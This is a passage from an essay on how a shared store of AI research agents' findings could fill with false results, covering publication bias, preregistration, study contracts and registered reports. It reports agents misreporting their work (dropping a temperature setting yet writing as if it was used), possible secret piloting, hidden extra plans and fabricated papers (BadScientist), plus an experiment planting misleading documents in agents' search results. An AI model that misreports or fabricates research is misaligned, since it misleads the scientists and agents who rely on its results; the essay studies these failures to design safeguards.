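An agent usually uses more than one entry, so a share of false results that seems tolerable to someone reading single papers can be too high for further work. If a new result needs five entries to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 11% when 64% of the store's findings are true (0.64⁵) and 0.4% when 33% are. For a 90% chance that all five are true, about 98% of the findings would have to be true.

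This probably overstates the harm, because agents cite many papers that their conclusions do not depend on. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models how a single error spreads among collaborating agents, similarly counts a claim as adopted only when an agent commits to it or uses it as a premise, not when the agent merely repeats it. Agents can also discover some errors when they build on earlier results. For example, an agent that combines a useless prompt with a new method may notice that the prompt adds nothing.

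Agents sometimes test an entry before they rely on it. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, where about ten thousand agents work in laboratories that compete for computing time. One laboratory reported a small gain from growing a language model out of a smaller trained one. Another rebuilt the whole training process, counted the computing used to train the small model against the same budget, and found an advantage more than twice as large. Several other laboratories also tested the claim, and the laboratories still disagree. The papers have had no outside review, so it is unclear who is right.

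The assumption that entries are independent is also questionable. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that agents built on the same model share its blind spots. If so, false entries will tend to occur together, and the chance that all five are true is higher than 11%. In the extreme case where the five entries are either all true or all false, it is 64%. But shared errors are harder to notice, because an agent that compares the false entries will find no conflict between them.

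Direct evidence suggests that agents are poor at filtering out false entries. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted misleading documents among the search results of agents that write long research reports. A single document raised the average share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Its position in the search results made little difference, and adding more misleading documents did not consistently raise the share further. All the documents had earlier failed a check by five language models with search tools, including the models that ran the open-source agents. The agents could apparently recognise a falsehood when checking it was their only task, but they often missed it during a longer one. Instructions to verify evidence and a second agent that corrected the report both helped, but neither solved the problem.

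If agents adopted false entries in a store at the same 54.7% rate, an agent that read five entries would have a 33% chance of adopting no false ones, instead of 11%. With five undisclosed analyses per hypothesis, the chance would be 10% instead of 0.4%. This adjustment is only rough, because Zhu and colleagues wrote their documents to look credible and followed single agents. Their experiment therefore does not measure how far an error spreads once other agents cite the report.

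### When negative results stay out of the store

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) show in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* how repeated testing, which should eventually correct errors, can turn a false claim into an accepted fact. In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their belief after each publication as if they were seeing all the tests. The process ends when belief rises above an upper limit, such as 99.9%, and readers accept the claim as fact, or when it falls below a lower limit and they reject the claim.

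At the running example's rates, a published positive result multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by 16, and a published negative result divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.20). If the claim is false, 1,000 tests produce about 50 positive and 950 negative results. The negative results far outweigh the positive ones when researchers publish everything. But if they publish only 5% of the negative results, readers see about 50 of each kind and grow more confident in the false claim, because each positive result shifts the odds more than each negative one.

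The two forces balance when 50 × ln 16 equals 950 × *s* × ln 4.75, where *s* is the share of negative results that researchers publish. The threshold is therefore about 9%. Below it, each new publication makes readers more confident in the false claim on average, so requiring more published evidence before accepting the claim does not help. The threshold is higher when tests are weaker. In one of Nissen and colleagues' examples, with 60% power, a false claim will probably be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. In the model, true claims are nearly always accepted, so the harm from publication bias is mainly that readers accept false claims.

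These thresholds are close to what happens in practice. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative.

Undisclosed analyses make matters much worse, because readers still assume a 5% false positive rate. With five independent analyses per test, the threshold rises from 9% to about 52%. With nine or more analyses, belief in a false claim grows on average even if every negative result reaches readers. Terra's 44% false positive rate in Liu's experiment would also be high enough to cause this.

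The model leaves out some of the ways science corrects false claims. Researchers may lose interest in a disputed claim before it becomes accepted. A false fact also eventually conflicts with other findings, but the model follows only one claim in isolation. It also assumes that readers never correct for the missing results. When Nissen and colleagues made negative results easier to publish as belief in a claim grew, far fewer false claims became accepted in many of the cases they tried.

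A store of agents' results could do better than human journals here, since software can easily record every run and show readers how many were negative. Research City records negative results, and it awards computing time to proposals before their results exist, so a laboratory loses no funding when its idea fails. The store's search function also has to return those records. Chauhan notes that a query built around a hypothesis often resembles the abstracts that support it more closely than reports of null results. If a search returned every relevant positive entry but only one in ten of the negative ones, the share of negative results reaching readers would be barely above the 9% threshold, even if the store had kept everything.

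## Fixing the analysis plan before the experiment runs

An agent that commits to one analysis per hypothesis before seeing the data cannot try five analyses and report only the best. If every agent in the running example made this commitment, the share of results that are true would rise from 33% to 64%. The agents would miss 20 true findings that repeated attempts would have caught, and 45 false findings would remain because chance produces them even under the most careful plan.

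To restore the 64%, the plan has to settle every choice the agent could otherwise make after seeing results, and the store has to be able to check whether the agent followed the plan. Preregistration by human researchers has often fallen short on both requirements.

### What the plan has to specify

The 2,430 versions in Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring came from only six choices: nine models from three families, three system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a question), three anchor distances, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. For each version she calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the language models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1, depending on the version.

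With that much variation, a researcher could pick one favourable version from each of three model families and report that a human-like bias holds across all of them. This would look like a robustness check, even though most of the other versions would give different results. The range probably overstates the problem for a typical study, because each version used a single question and researchers normally average over several. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

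She proposes a preregistration template that covers these choices. The plan records the exact version of each model, since a name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions. For a model that runs on a provider's servers, it also records the date of access, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. It includes the full text of the prompts and the sampling settings, including temperature and random seeds. It also sets limits on answer length, time and retries, because an agent could otherwise produce the difference it expects by allowing one condition longer answers, more time or more retries.

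Under the template, the analysis plan specifies the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect size. It also states what happens when a model refuses to answer or gives an answer that the software cannot read. A researcher can exclude such answers, retry them, fill in a value or count them as a separate category, and each option may give a different result. If a language model scores the answers, the plan also specifies that model and its instructions.

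Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is legitimate, but readers need to know about it, because the researcher may have kept the prompt that happened to produce the expected pattern. A plan to check robustness has to list every variant in advance, and the paper has to report them all. Positive results from three models are much stronger evidence if those were the only models tested than if the researcher tested six and left out the three that failed.

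Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because expense used to limit the search for a favourable version. Others would rely on published code, because anyone can rerun a computational experiment. But the code shows only the version the researcher kept, and few reviewers have time to try the alternatives themselves.

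### A short plan for a prompt experiment

Here is an invented plan for the kind of experiment that AgentRxiv's laboratories ran. Under prompt A, a model is to give one line of reasoning, and under prompt B it is to compare several.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does B give more correct answers to mathematics problems than A? |
| Models | Three small models, each with its exact version and access date |
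| Prompts | Full text of A and B, including system prompts |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; random seeds 1 to 4; fixed limits on answer length and running time |
| Data | 800 listed problems that no pilot has used |
| Expected runs | 2 prompts × 3 models × 4 seeds = 24 runs, each covering all 800 problems |
| Exclusions | None; refusals, unreadable answers and answers that hit the length limit count as wrong |
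| Failed runs | Up to two retries with the same seed, after which missing answers count as wrong |
| Primary outcome | Accuracy with B minus accuracy with A, averaged over models and seeds |
| Decision rule | Claim a gain only if the 95% confidence interval, from resampling the problems, lies wholly above zero |
| Permitted change | If a model scores above 90% with A on the first 100 problems, switch that model to a listed set of harder problems for both prompts |
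| Pilot history | Fifteen versions of B, tried on one model with 200 other problems; the plan uses the best |
| Exploratory analysis | Accuracy by topic, labelled as exploratory |

Several entries prevent the agent from making choices that would favor prompt B. Prompt B produces longer answers, so more of them will hit the length limit, and excluding those answers as incomplete would make B look better than it is. The permitted change depends only on how well the models do with prompt A, so the agent cannot respond to poor results for B by switching to new problems. The pilot history shows that the agent selected this version of B for its score, but that choice cannot inflate the final result because the pilot used different problems.

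The agent can still explore beyond the plan. If B turns out to help only on geometry, the agent can report that, as long as it presents the pattern as a new hypothesis for another study to test.

### Binding the plan to the code

A timestamped document would show what the agent intended, but somebody would still have to compare it with what the agent did. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes to automate much of this comparison with a study contract. The contract is a structured record of the question, the scope of the claim, the data, the conditions to compare, the metrics and decision rules, the expected runs, the evidence the claim requires, the approvals, and the rules for changing course. An agent can read the contract and propose revisions, but only a person can approve them, through a login the agent cannot use.

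On approval, the system computes a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the agent later edits a prompt, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval lapses. At approval, the system also records the version of the compiler, the program that turns the plan into runnable jobs. It keeps further records linking the plan to the instructions for each run and to the outputs it collects.

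Comparing the fingerprints of the approved plan and the executed run would have caught one of the failures in AgentRxiv, where agents removed an unsupported temperature setting and wrote the paper as if they had used it. The fingerprints would have differed because the temperature settings did. However, matching fingerprints only show that nothing changed along the way. The compiler may still have translated the plan wrongly, and the check assumes that the agent cannot rewrite the record of what ran.

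The contract also has to define which changes matter, because a parameter's name doesn't reliably show this. Changing the batch size, the number of examples a model processes at each training step, can alter how the model learns, even though it looks like an engineering detail that an agent might adjust to fit the available memory. Waks and Glocker therefore let each contract declare whether a change of batch size stays within the approved study.

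The list of expected runs guards against results being dropped unnoticed. In Waks and Glocker's example, a study plans 24 runs and 20 succeed, but the final record must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run, so it cannot turn a failure into an extra success.

Suppose this happens in the prompt experiment, and all four failures are runs of prompt B on the third model, where its long answers exceed the time limit. An agent that reported only the 20 successful runs could drop the third model and claim a consistent gain on the other two, and nothing in the paper would look wrong. The contract shows that four runs are missing, and the plan's rule counts their missing answers as wrong. A different plan might treat failed runs differently, since Waks and Glocker require only that the rule be set before there are any results.

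### Freezing the rules for changing course

Research agents are useful partly because they react to what they find, and a plan that fixed every step would prevent that. Waks and Glocker's contract therefore fixes the rules for adapting rather than the steps themselves. It states which decisions may depend on results, which options the agent may search, when the agent must stop, and which changes need new approval. To go beyond these limits, the agent can request an amendment or start a separate exploratory study, whose claims carry less weight.

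Vaccaro's template has a similar option for experiments run in stages. A researcher might write that if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, the next stage will give the model 500 more tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one). If accuracy exceeds 90%, the next stage will use harder questions. The researcher can still change the experiment between stages, but has to decide how before knowing which choice would help.

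Waks and Glocker's prototype can enforce rules about which attempts may start and when to retry them, but rules for stopping early or for running on several computing systems exist only as specifications. In one audit, the prototype blocked 11 of 14 unauthorised actions, and the audit did not reach the other three.

Human approval would also be hard to sustain in a busy store. The agent groups that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran produced papers faster than one person could read them, and they would presumably produce plans even faster. A store could freeze routine plans automatically and keep human approval for the rest. Automatic freezing would still prevent later edits, but nobody would have judged whether the plan was good.

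### Finding faults without the plan

Contracts are needed because even a capable language model sometimes cannot spot these faults from the finished study alone. Waks and Glocker give a simple reason. Suppose a study's files lack a certain measurement. The claim should fail if the plan required the measurement, but it may stand if the plan made it optional. The files are identical in both cases, so a judge given only the files must give the same answer to both, however capable it is.

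They illustrated this with eight small study packages and a faulty copy of each. A simple program with access to the approved plans flagged all eight faulty copies and none of the sound ones. Eighteen language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then judged each package separately, without seeing the plan. The models could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain.

| Fault in the package | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
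|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the approved plan or compiler does not match | 18 |
| Unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules between conditions | 17 |
| Claim about outside settings based only on internal evidence | 17 |
| Incomplete list of files for reconstructing the study | 17 |
| Executed work differs from the approved work | 16 |
| File does not match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
| No statement of how the study split and grouped its data | 2 |
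| Required measurement missing | 1 |

The models found nearly every fault that showed up as a contradiction inside the package but almost always missed the two omissions. A missing statement about the data split can be serious. For example, if scans from the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the test score will be too high. The models never called a faulty package clean, but they abstained in 32 of 144 cases and returned no usable answer in eight. On sound packages, they abstained in 63 of 144 cases and wrongly reported a defect in one.

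Waks and Glocker acknowledge the limits of this test. They wrote the packages and planted the faults themselves. The program had the approved plan and a rule designed for the particular fault, and the models had neither, so the test cannot separate the value of the plan from the value of being told what to look for. A fair comparison would give the program and the models the same information, and nobody has run one. The 288 judgements are also repeated readings of the same eight pairs, so they are much weaker evidence than judgements of 288 different pairs would be.

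The models' scores of 1 and 2 out of 18 may partly reflect their instructions. These listed both omissions as examples of defects, but also included the rules that absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect and that the models should abstain if the package held too little information. Some of the models may have noticed the gap and abstained. If a store treated such abstentions as a reason to consult the plan, the models would be more useful than their scores imply.

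It is also unknown whether contracts would improve research. An agent that earns credit for complying with its contract could propose narrow studies that are easy to complete but interest no one. Waks and Glocker suggest testing this by holding the task fixed and measuring the scientific value of the results separately from compliance.

### What preregistration did for human research

Medicine has the longest experience with registration, and the apparent effect there is large. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials,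 but none of the earlier ones, had registered their primary outcome before publication.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. Without registration, the researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards and claimed success in about half of the 25, close to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. There were few trials, and other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary cardiovascular care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Tougher comparisons do not account for the difference, because the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% and 60%). Nor does a preference for publishing positive results, which would have pushed the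 numbers up.

Economics offers a more direct test, because its main registry lets researchers register a trial without an analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues looked for an excess of results that only just reached significance, a typical sign of p-hacking or of journals preferring significant results.

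Registration alone made no detectable difference to the excess of results around the 5% significance threshold, but the excess was smaller when registration came with an analysis plan. This fits the idea that a registration helps only if it restricts what the researcher can do later. Many registrations do not, and one in economics may contain little more than a title, some dates and a brief description of the trial.

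The comparison has limits too. Researchers who write detailed plans may be more careful in other ways. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, so researchers could have seen early data before registering. They also found little p-hacking in these trials to begin with. They warn that the benefit might shrink if journals made plans compulsory, because people would then write them just to satisfy the requirement. A store that required a plan from every agent would face the same risk.

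Machine learning has little experience with preregistration. AI conferences and journals do not require it, according to *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025). NeurIPS hosted workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions.

### Plans that researchers do not follow

A good plan achieves little if nobody compares it with the paper. The COMPare project checked clinical trials in five leading medical journals against their registrations or protocols. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) followed up 58 trials that had misreported their outcomes. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives the project's totals. Across 67 trials, researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, or about five of each per trial. The count includes secondary outcomes, so many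 of the switches may not have affected the main conclusion. Still, the journals had publicly endorsed reporting standards against this practice.

Psychology has similar problems. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz) reviews several studies of how closely researchers follow their plans. One found that for about half of preregistered psychology experiments, researchers did not report all the hypotheses they had registered. Another compared 300 papers with their preregistrations and found that the plans often lacked detail and that researchers often departed from them without saying so.

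Even specialists in research reform have wrongly described analyses as preregistered. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social science replicated very well when laboratories used rigorous methods, including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Among other problems, the paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but those behind its main claim were not. Critics could establish this because the project's records were public.

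A store's clearest advantage over a journal is in checking for such departures. The COMPare team had to read every trial by hand, while software can compare each planned outcome with each reported one as soon as an agent submits a paper. Zhang and colleagues found departures from the plan in 18% to 33% of papers, depending on the agent.

Rejecting every departure from the plan would be a mistake, because a plan may contain an error or rest on a false assumption, and following it would then give a worse answer. The store can accept a disclosed and justified change as long as it treats the new analysis as exploratory. Ideally the paper would also report the result of the originally planned analysis, so readers can see how much the change mattered.

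### Plans too vague to restrict anything

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still p-hack if the plan leaves enough analysis choices open. Maziarz cites a simulation by Simmons and colleagues in which five undisclosed choices, such as adding more participants or switching between two outcomes, raised the false positive rate from 5% to over 60%. At that rate, the 900 false hypotheses in the running example would produce more than 540 false positives.

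Human researchers often leave gaps in their plans without meaning to. Maziarz describes a study that observed medical researchers during a preregistered trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative, so they could not have known to include those decisions in the plan.

Agents can avoid much of this vagueness by registering the analysis code itself. Before the experiment starts, the agent writes the full script, runs it on invented data to check that it works, and freezes it. The script has to handle every exclusion and every missing value, or it will not run. Vagueness can then remain only in parts that the code does not settle, such as an instruction to a language model to remove low-quality answers. To find these parts, a store could have a second agent write its own script from the written plan. Where the two scripts differ, the plan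 is probably ambiguous.

### Secret pilots

The most serious weakness of a frozen plan is that the agent may already know the result. It can run five analyses in private, pick the one with the most favorable result, and register it as if it were new. The code will still match the plan, and the timestamp will still come before the official run.

Suppose that agents in the running example do this for 30% of their hypotheses and behave honestly with the rest. The honest 70% yields 56 true and about 32 false findings. The other 30% yields 30 true and 61 false ones, because the registered analysis repeats the best of five on the same data. Overall, 48% of the findings are true, compared with 64% if no agents cheat. Even if agents cheat on only one hypothesis in ten, the share drops from 64% to 57%. All of these findings would carry the same preregistered label, which might lead other agents to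 trust them more.

The damage depends on whether the official run reuses the pilot data. If the data is fresh, an analysis that did well in the pilot by luck has no advantage over any other, and the false positive rate returns to 5%. Experiments on language models fall somewhere between these cases. Asking the same model the same 500 questions with new random seeds removes the luck of individual answers, but a prompt that happens to suit those questions will suit them again. Some researchers therefore propose registering a plan for a model that does not exist yet.

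Even honest researchers may be unable to prove that they did not look at the data before fixing their plan. Brodeur and colleagues wrote an analysis plan for their own study of analysis plans, but they describe the study as exploratory because they cannot show that they posted the plan before running any analysis.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers confirm that they have not started collecting data and disclose their pilots. She accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie, but argues that a written statement makes the lie riskier and easier to expose. The risk of exposure may mean little to an agent, which has no career to lose. A store could instead require agents to work in an environment that records every run and model call, and fill in the pilot history from those records. But anyone who can also run the agent elsewhere can still pilot in secret, because the records would cover only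 work inside that environment.

### Many plans and one report

An agent can also register several plans and submit only the one that succeeds. Each plan is legitimate on its own and was registered before its result, but five independent plans per hypothesis bring the store back to 33%.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, has argued that it is easy to stop p-hacking but nearly impossible to stop researchers from leaving studies unreported. The blog treats unreported studies as the lesser problem in human research. That may not hold for agents, because an agent can abandon a study after an hour's work, whereas a psychologist has usually spent months on it.

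On the other hand, a registry can make unreported plans visible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central, machine-readable registry where AI systems must record each hypothesis before they start any simulation or automated laboratory test. Human researchers find registration burdensome, but an agent can register with one automatic request to a server, so skipping it would be deliberate. The registry would also record failed ideas, which published papers mostly leave out and which could help train later systems.

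To work as a gate, the registry would have to require an outcome for every plan, including abandoned ones, and show readers how many plans addressed the same question. The store could also hold back an agent's new findings until the agent reports what happened to its old plans. These rules depend on knowing who is behind each plan. An operator who runs five agents under different names could have each register one plan, and the five studies would look unrelated. Grouping plans by question as well as by author would help, because four failures and one success on the same question look suspicious whoever submitted them.

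### Plans chosen for novelty

Maziarz argues that preregistration would not end the replication crisis even if every plan were complete and everyone followed it. Journals reward results that differ from published ones, and small changes in design or analysis are often enough to produce a different result. Researchers therefore have a reason to register designs that are likely to contradict earlier work, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

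He gives examples that involve no dishonesty. A company that knows which patients respond best to its drug can register a trial that enrols only those patients. A researcher who suspects that an effect is concentrated in extreme cases can register a statistical method that gives extreme cases more weight. Such studies are careful and follow their plans, but their results contradict one another.

This could easily happen in a shared store. An agent can read every earlier entry before it designs its own study, and a score that rewards novelty would give it a reason to look for a variation that produces a new answer. It may not need a pilot to find one, because a language model trained on thousands of papers may predict fairly well which design will show an effect. That prediction would not appear in any record of its experiments.

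The objection seems to me less damaging to individual entries than to what other agents infer from them.

Even a strategically chosen plan keeps the false positive rate at 5% for the exact hypothesis it states. That hypothesis might be that prompt B beats prompt A on three named models with certain settings. Another agent that retrieves the paper makes an error if it concludes that prompt B helps in general. The 64% share of true results in the running example therefore applies to narrow claims, and it would be lower if agents read those claims broadly.

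Vaccaro discusses a related objection, that any single registered version of an experiment is arbitrary. She suggests registering a whole range of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results. Maziarz also lists this kind of analysis among the alternatives worth pursuing, though he expects conceptual difficulties. The approach suits agents because they can run hundreds of versions with little effort. But somebody still has to choose the range, and an agent seeking novelty could choose it strategically too.

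A study contract can limit overgeneralisation by fixing the scope of the claim before the results arrive. If the plan covers three models, the store can reject a paper that claims a gain for language models in general. Even without the contract, 17 of the 18 models in Waks and Glocker's test detected a claim that went beyond its evidence, so this may be one of the easier faults to catch on entry. It is harder to stop agents from overgeneralising later, when they combine several narrow findings from the store into a broad one.

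## Reviewing the plan before any result exists

A preregistered plan can commit an agent to a poor experiment. In a registered report, reviewers can ask for a better design before the agent runs the experiment.

### Two reviews and a promise

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a procedure in which researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, along with any pilot data. Reviewers consider whether the question makes sense, whether the sample is large enough, and whether the plan specifies what each possible outcome would mean. After revisions, the journal accepts the paper in principle, which commits it to publishing whether or not the results support the hypotheses, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. The researchers then register the approved plan and run the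 experiment.

The second review takes place once the results are in. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, labelled any unplanned analyses and drew conclusions that the evidence supports. They cannot reopen the research question or the methods. If a reviewer spots a flaw that everyone missed in the first review, the authors usually have to discuss it as a limitation, but the journal still publishes the paper.

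A promise to publish any result could reward sloppy experiments, so the plan can include quality checks that do not depend on the main result. For the prompt experiment in the previous section, it might require every model to get at least 95% of a set of trivial sums right, since a model that fails is probably set up wrongly. The journal can then reject a paper because the set-up was broken, but not because prompt B brought no gain. Such rejections are very rare, and there had been none at three journals where Chambers handles registered reports.

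Authors sometimes have to depart from the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, they may make only minor changes after acceptance, and only with the editor's approval. They may still add exploratory analyses.

### The same steps in a shared store

| Step | At a journal | In a shared store |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Experts review the plan, often over several months | AI reviewers read every plan within minutes, and people read a sample |
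| Acceptance in principle | The journal promises to publish the paper | The store promises to record the result, and the agent receives its credit now |
| Experiment | The authors run it and write it up | The agent runs it, and the store creates an entry from the logs even if the agent never writes a paper |
| Need to deviate | The editor approves minor changes | The agent pauses and asks; a change approved before any outcome data exist becomes part of the plan, and a later one makes the analysis exploratory |
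| Second review | Reviewers compare the paper with the plan | Software makes the comparison, and a reviewer judges whether the conclusions follow |

A promise of publication doesn't influence an agent, which responds to its instructions and the scores it receives. If its operator keeps rewarding papers for high accuracy, as the automatic score in AgentRxiv probably did, acceptance in principle won't change the agent's behavior. The operator would have to score the plan before the experiment, then score whether the agent followed it.

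The automatic entry deals with a different problem, unreported null results (those in which a test finds no significant effect). *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* finds that these results go missing because researchers choose not to write them up. A store that runs the experiments in its own environment already has the outcome, so it doesn't depend on researchers to submit it, as a journal does.

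Journals take months to complete the first review, which is too long for an agent that can finish a study in an hour. Chambers and Tzavella suggest a rolling version, in which reviewers follow a project in a shared workspace and approve each addition to the plan. They had in mind fields such as virology, where one experiment often leads to the next within days. The idea suits agents, but reviewers would know the earlier results when they approved the later steps. The store would therefore have to treat the whole series as one study and count all of its tests.

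Fast review also makes it easy for an agent to reword a rejected plan and resubmit it until a reviewer accepts it. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a bad plan one time in five, an agent that submits it up to five times has a 67% chance of getting it accepted (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming each review is independent. The store should keep rejected plans and show them to whoever reviews the next version.

Plan review does not prevent an agent from secretly piloting the experiment before submitting its plan. If it has, the review amounts to what journals call results-blind review, in which the authors know the results but the reviewers do not. Chambers and Tzavella point out that this format leaves authors free to p-hack. Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking for a change that the pilot is unlikely to have covered, such as a different set of problems.

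### What null results are worth

If the store in the running example records every outcome, it gains 875 null results. Of these, 855 concern false hypotheses and 20 concern real effects that the tests missed, so 98% are correct. The share of positive results that are true stays at 64%, because recording the null results removes no false positives.

Other agents that later search the store can avoid repeating 855 dead ends, and if several agents have tested the same hypothesis, they can see the failures alongside the one success. If searches return the null results too, a complete record also keeps the store far above the 9% threshold from Nissen and colleagues' model.

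The 98% makes the tests look better than they are, since 90% of the hypotheses were false. With 30% power instead of 80%, the tests would miss 70 real effects, and 92% of the null results would still be correct. A null result from such a test is barely more informative than assuming the hypothesis is false. Many journals therefore require high power, often 90%, at the first review. A store could also require high power, and state in each null entry how large an effect the test could reliably have detected.

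Even a strong test that finds no effect does not necessarily show that there is none. Chambers and Tzavella advise reviewers to check that the planned analysis can support a conclusion of no effect. One suitable method is equivalence testing, in which researchers name the smallest effect that would matter, say two points of accuracy, and test whether the true effect is smaller. Requiring such an analysis could have helped in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where an agent argued that no method could work.

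### What registered reports changed in human research

Psychology journals began offering registered reports in 2013. Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals that offered them and 483 completed papers. Relatively few researchers choose the format when it is optional. *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* reports that *PLOS One* has published 62 completed registered reports since 2020, compared with 2,726 study protocols, a separate article type for research plans, since 2021.

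*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% rate of positive results is too high to reflect everything psychologists find. With 80% power, researchers who tested only true hypotheses would still get a negative result one time in five. Most likely, some negative results stayed unpublished and others became positive through p-hacking or a rewritten hypothesis.

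The 44% is harder to interpret, because authors choose which studies to submit as registered reports. Guaranteed publication may encourage them to submit their riskiest ideas. About half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications, and people often replicate findings they doubt. Authors who choose the format may also already be more careful than others.

When a smaller share of results is positive, a larger share of those positives can still be false. Suppose that agents send only hypotheses that are unlikely to be true to plan review, so that 5% of the tested hypotheses are true instead of 10%. The share of tests with a positive result falls from 12.5% to about 9%, but the share of positives that are false rises from 36% to 54%.

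Parapsychology, which studies claims such as telepathy, provides a more informative comparison. One of its journals published registered reports alongside ordinary papers for 17 years from 1976. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman and colleagues found that 28.4% of the 232 tests in the ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% of the 131 tests in the registered reports. If telepathy and similar powers do not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The rate in the registered reports is compatible with 5% (its confidence interval is 4.0% to 16.8%), while the rate in the ordinary papers is far above it. A difference in topics did not explain the gap. However, researchers chose which format to use, and there were only 25 registered reports.

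It is also unclear how much the review adds beyond freezing the plan. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz that found a median effect size of 0.16 in preregistered psychology papers and 0.36 in others. The registered reports averaged 0.18, similar to the 0.22 in papers preregistered without such a review. Much of the reduction may therefore come from the plan itself.

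Reviewers might still improve a study in ways that effect sizes do not capture. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues (2021), in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The raters used 19 criteria and judged eight of them before they knew the results. They rated the registered reports much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. Half of the pairs matched a registered report with an ordinary paper that had the same lead author or journal, which removes some of the differences between researchers who choose the format and those who do not. The Center for Open Science promotes registered reports, but its *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) calls the study observational.

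Only random assignment could show how much of this the format causes. Nosek (2022) proposed a randomised trial of registered reports in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, and HigherGov lists a US National Science Foundation award for it.

### Registered reports in AI research

AI research has hardly tried reviewing plans in advance, apart from the little-used NeurIPS workshops. *The Case Against Registered Reports* (Gundersen, 2021) found that none of the twenty top-ranked AI journals accepted registered reports, though 18 encouraged authors to share code and data.

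Gundersen concludes that he cannot build a case against registered reports, although his title suggests one. He considers and rejects several excuses the field might offer. At top conferences, 81% of papers report experiments, so AI researchers cannot say their field is mostly theoretical. They also cannot say it is already rigorous enough, because later studies failed to confirm many claimed improvements in recommender systems and image generation.

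He accepts that registered reports have limits. They do not suit theoretical work or the exploratory experiments that produce hypotheses. They slow down researchers who are racing to publish a new idea. They also fit badly with AI conferences, which have one deadline and one round of review, and which the field relies on to spread results quickly.

A store that takes plans at any time and reviews them within minutes would largely avoid the problems with speed and deadlines. A timestamp on the accepted plan could also establish who had the idea first. But theory and exploration would still need a different route into the store, and agents do a lot of exploring. The agents in AgentRxiv's laboratory, for example, were looking for any prompt that would raise accuracy. They could have used a registered report only at the end, to test the winning prompt.

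### How AI reviewers judge finished papers

A busy store would have to rely mostly on AI reviewers. Researchers have tested such reviewers on finished papers, with mixed results.

In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent running GPT-5 wrote papers without doing any experiments. It invented the data and used tricks such as claiming huge gains, comparing its method only with weak alternatives, or adding precise-looking statistics. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the text. To set the pass mark, Jiang and colleagues had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and chose the mark that best matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.

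At that threshold, the reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed huge gains and 32% of those that relied on weak baselines. A slightly lower threshold raised these rates to 82% and 49%.

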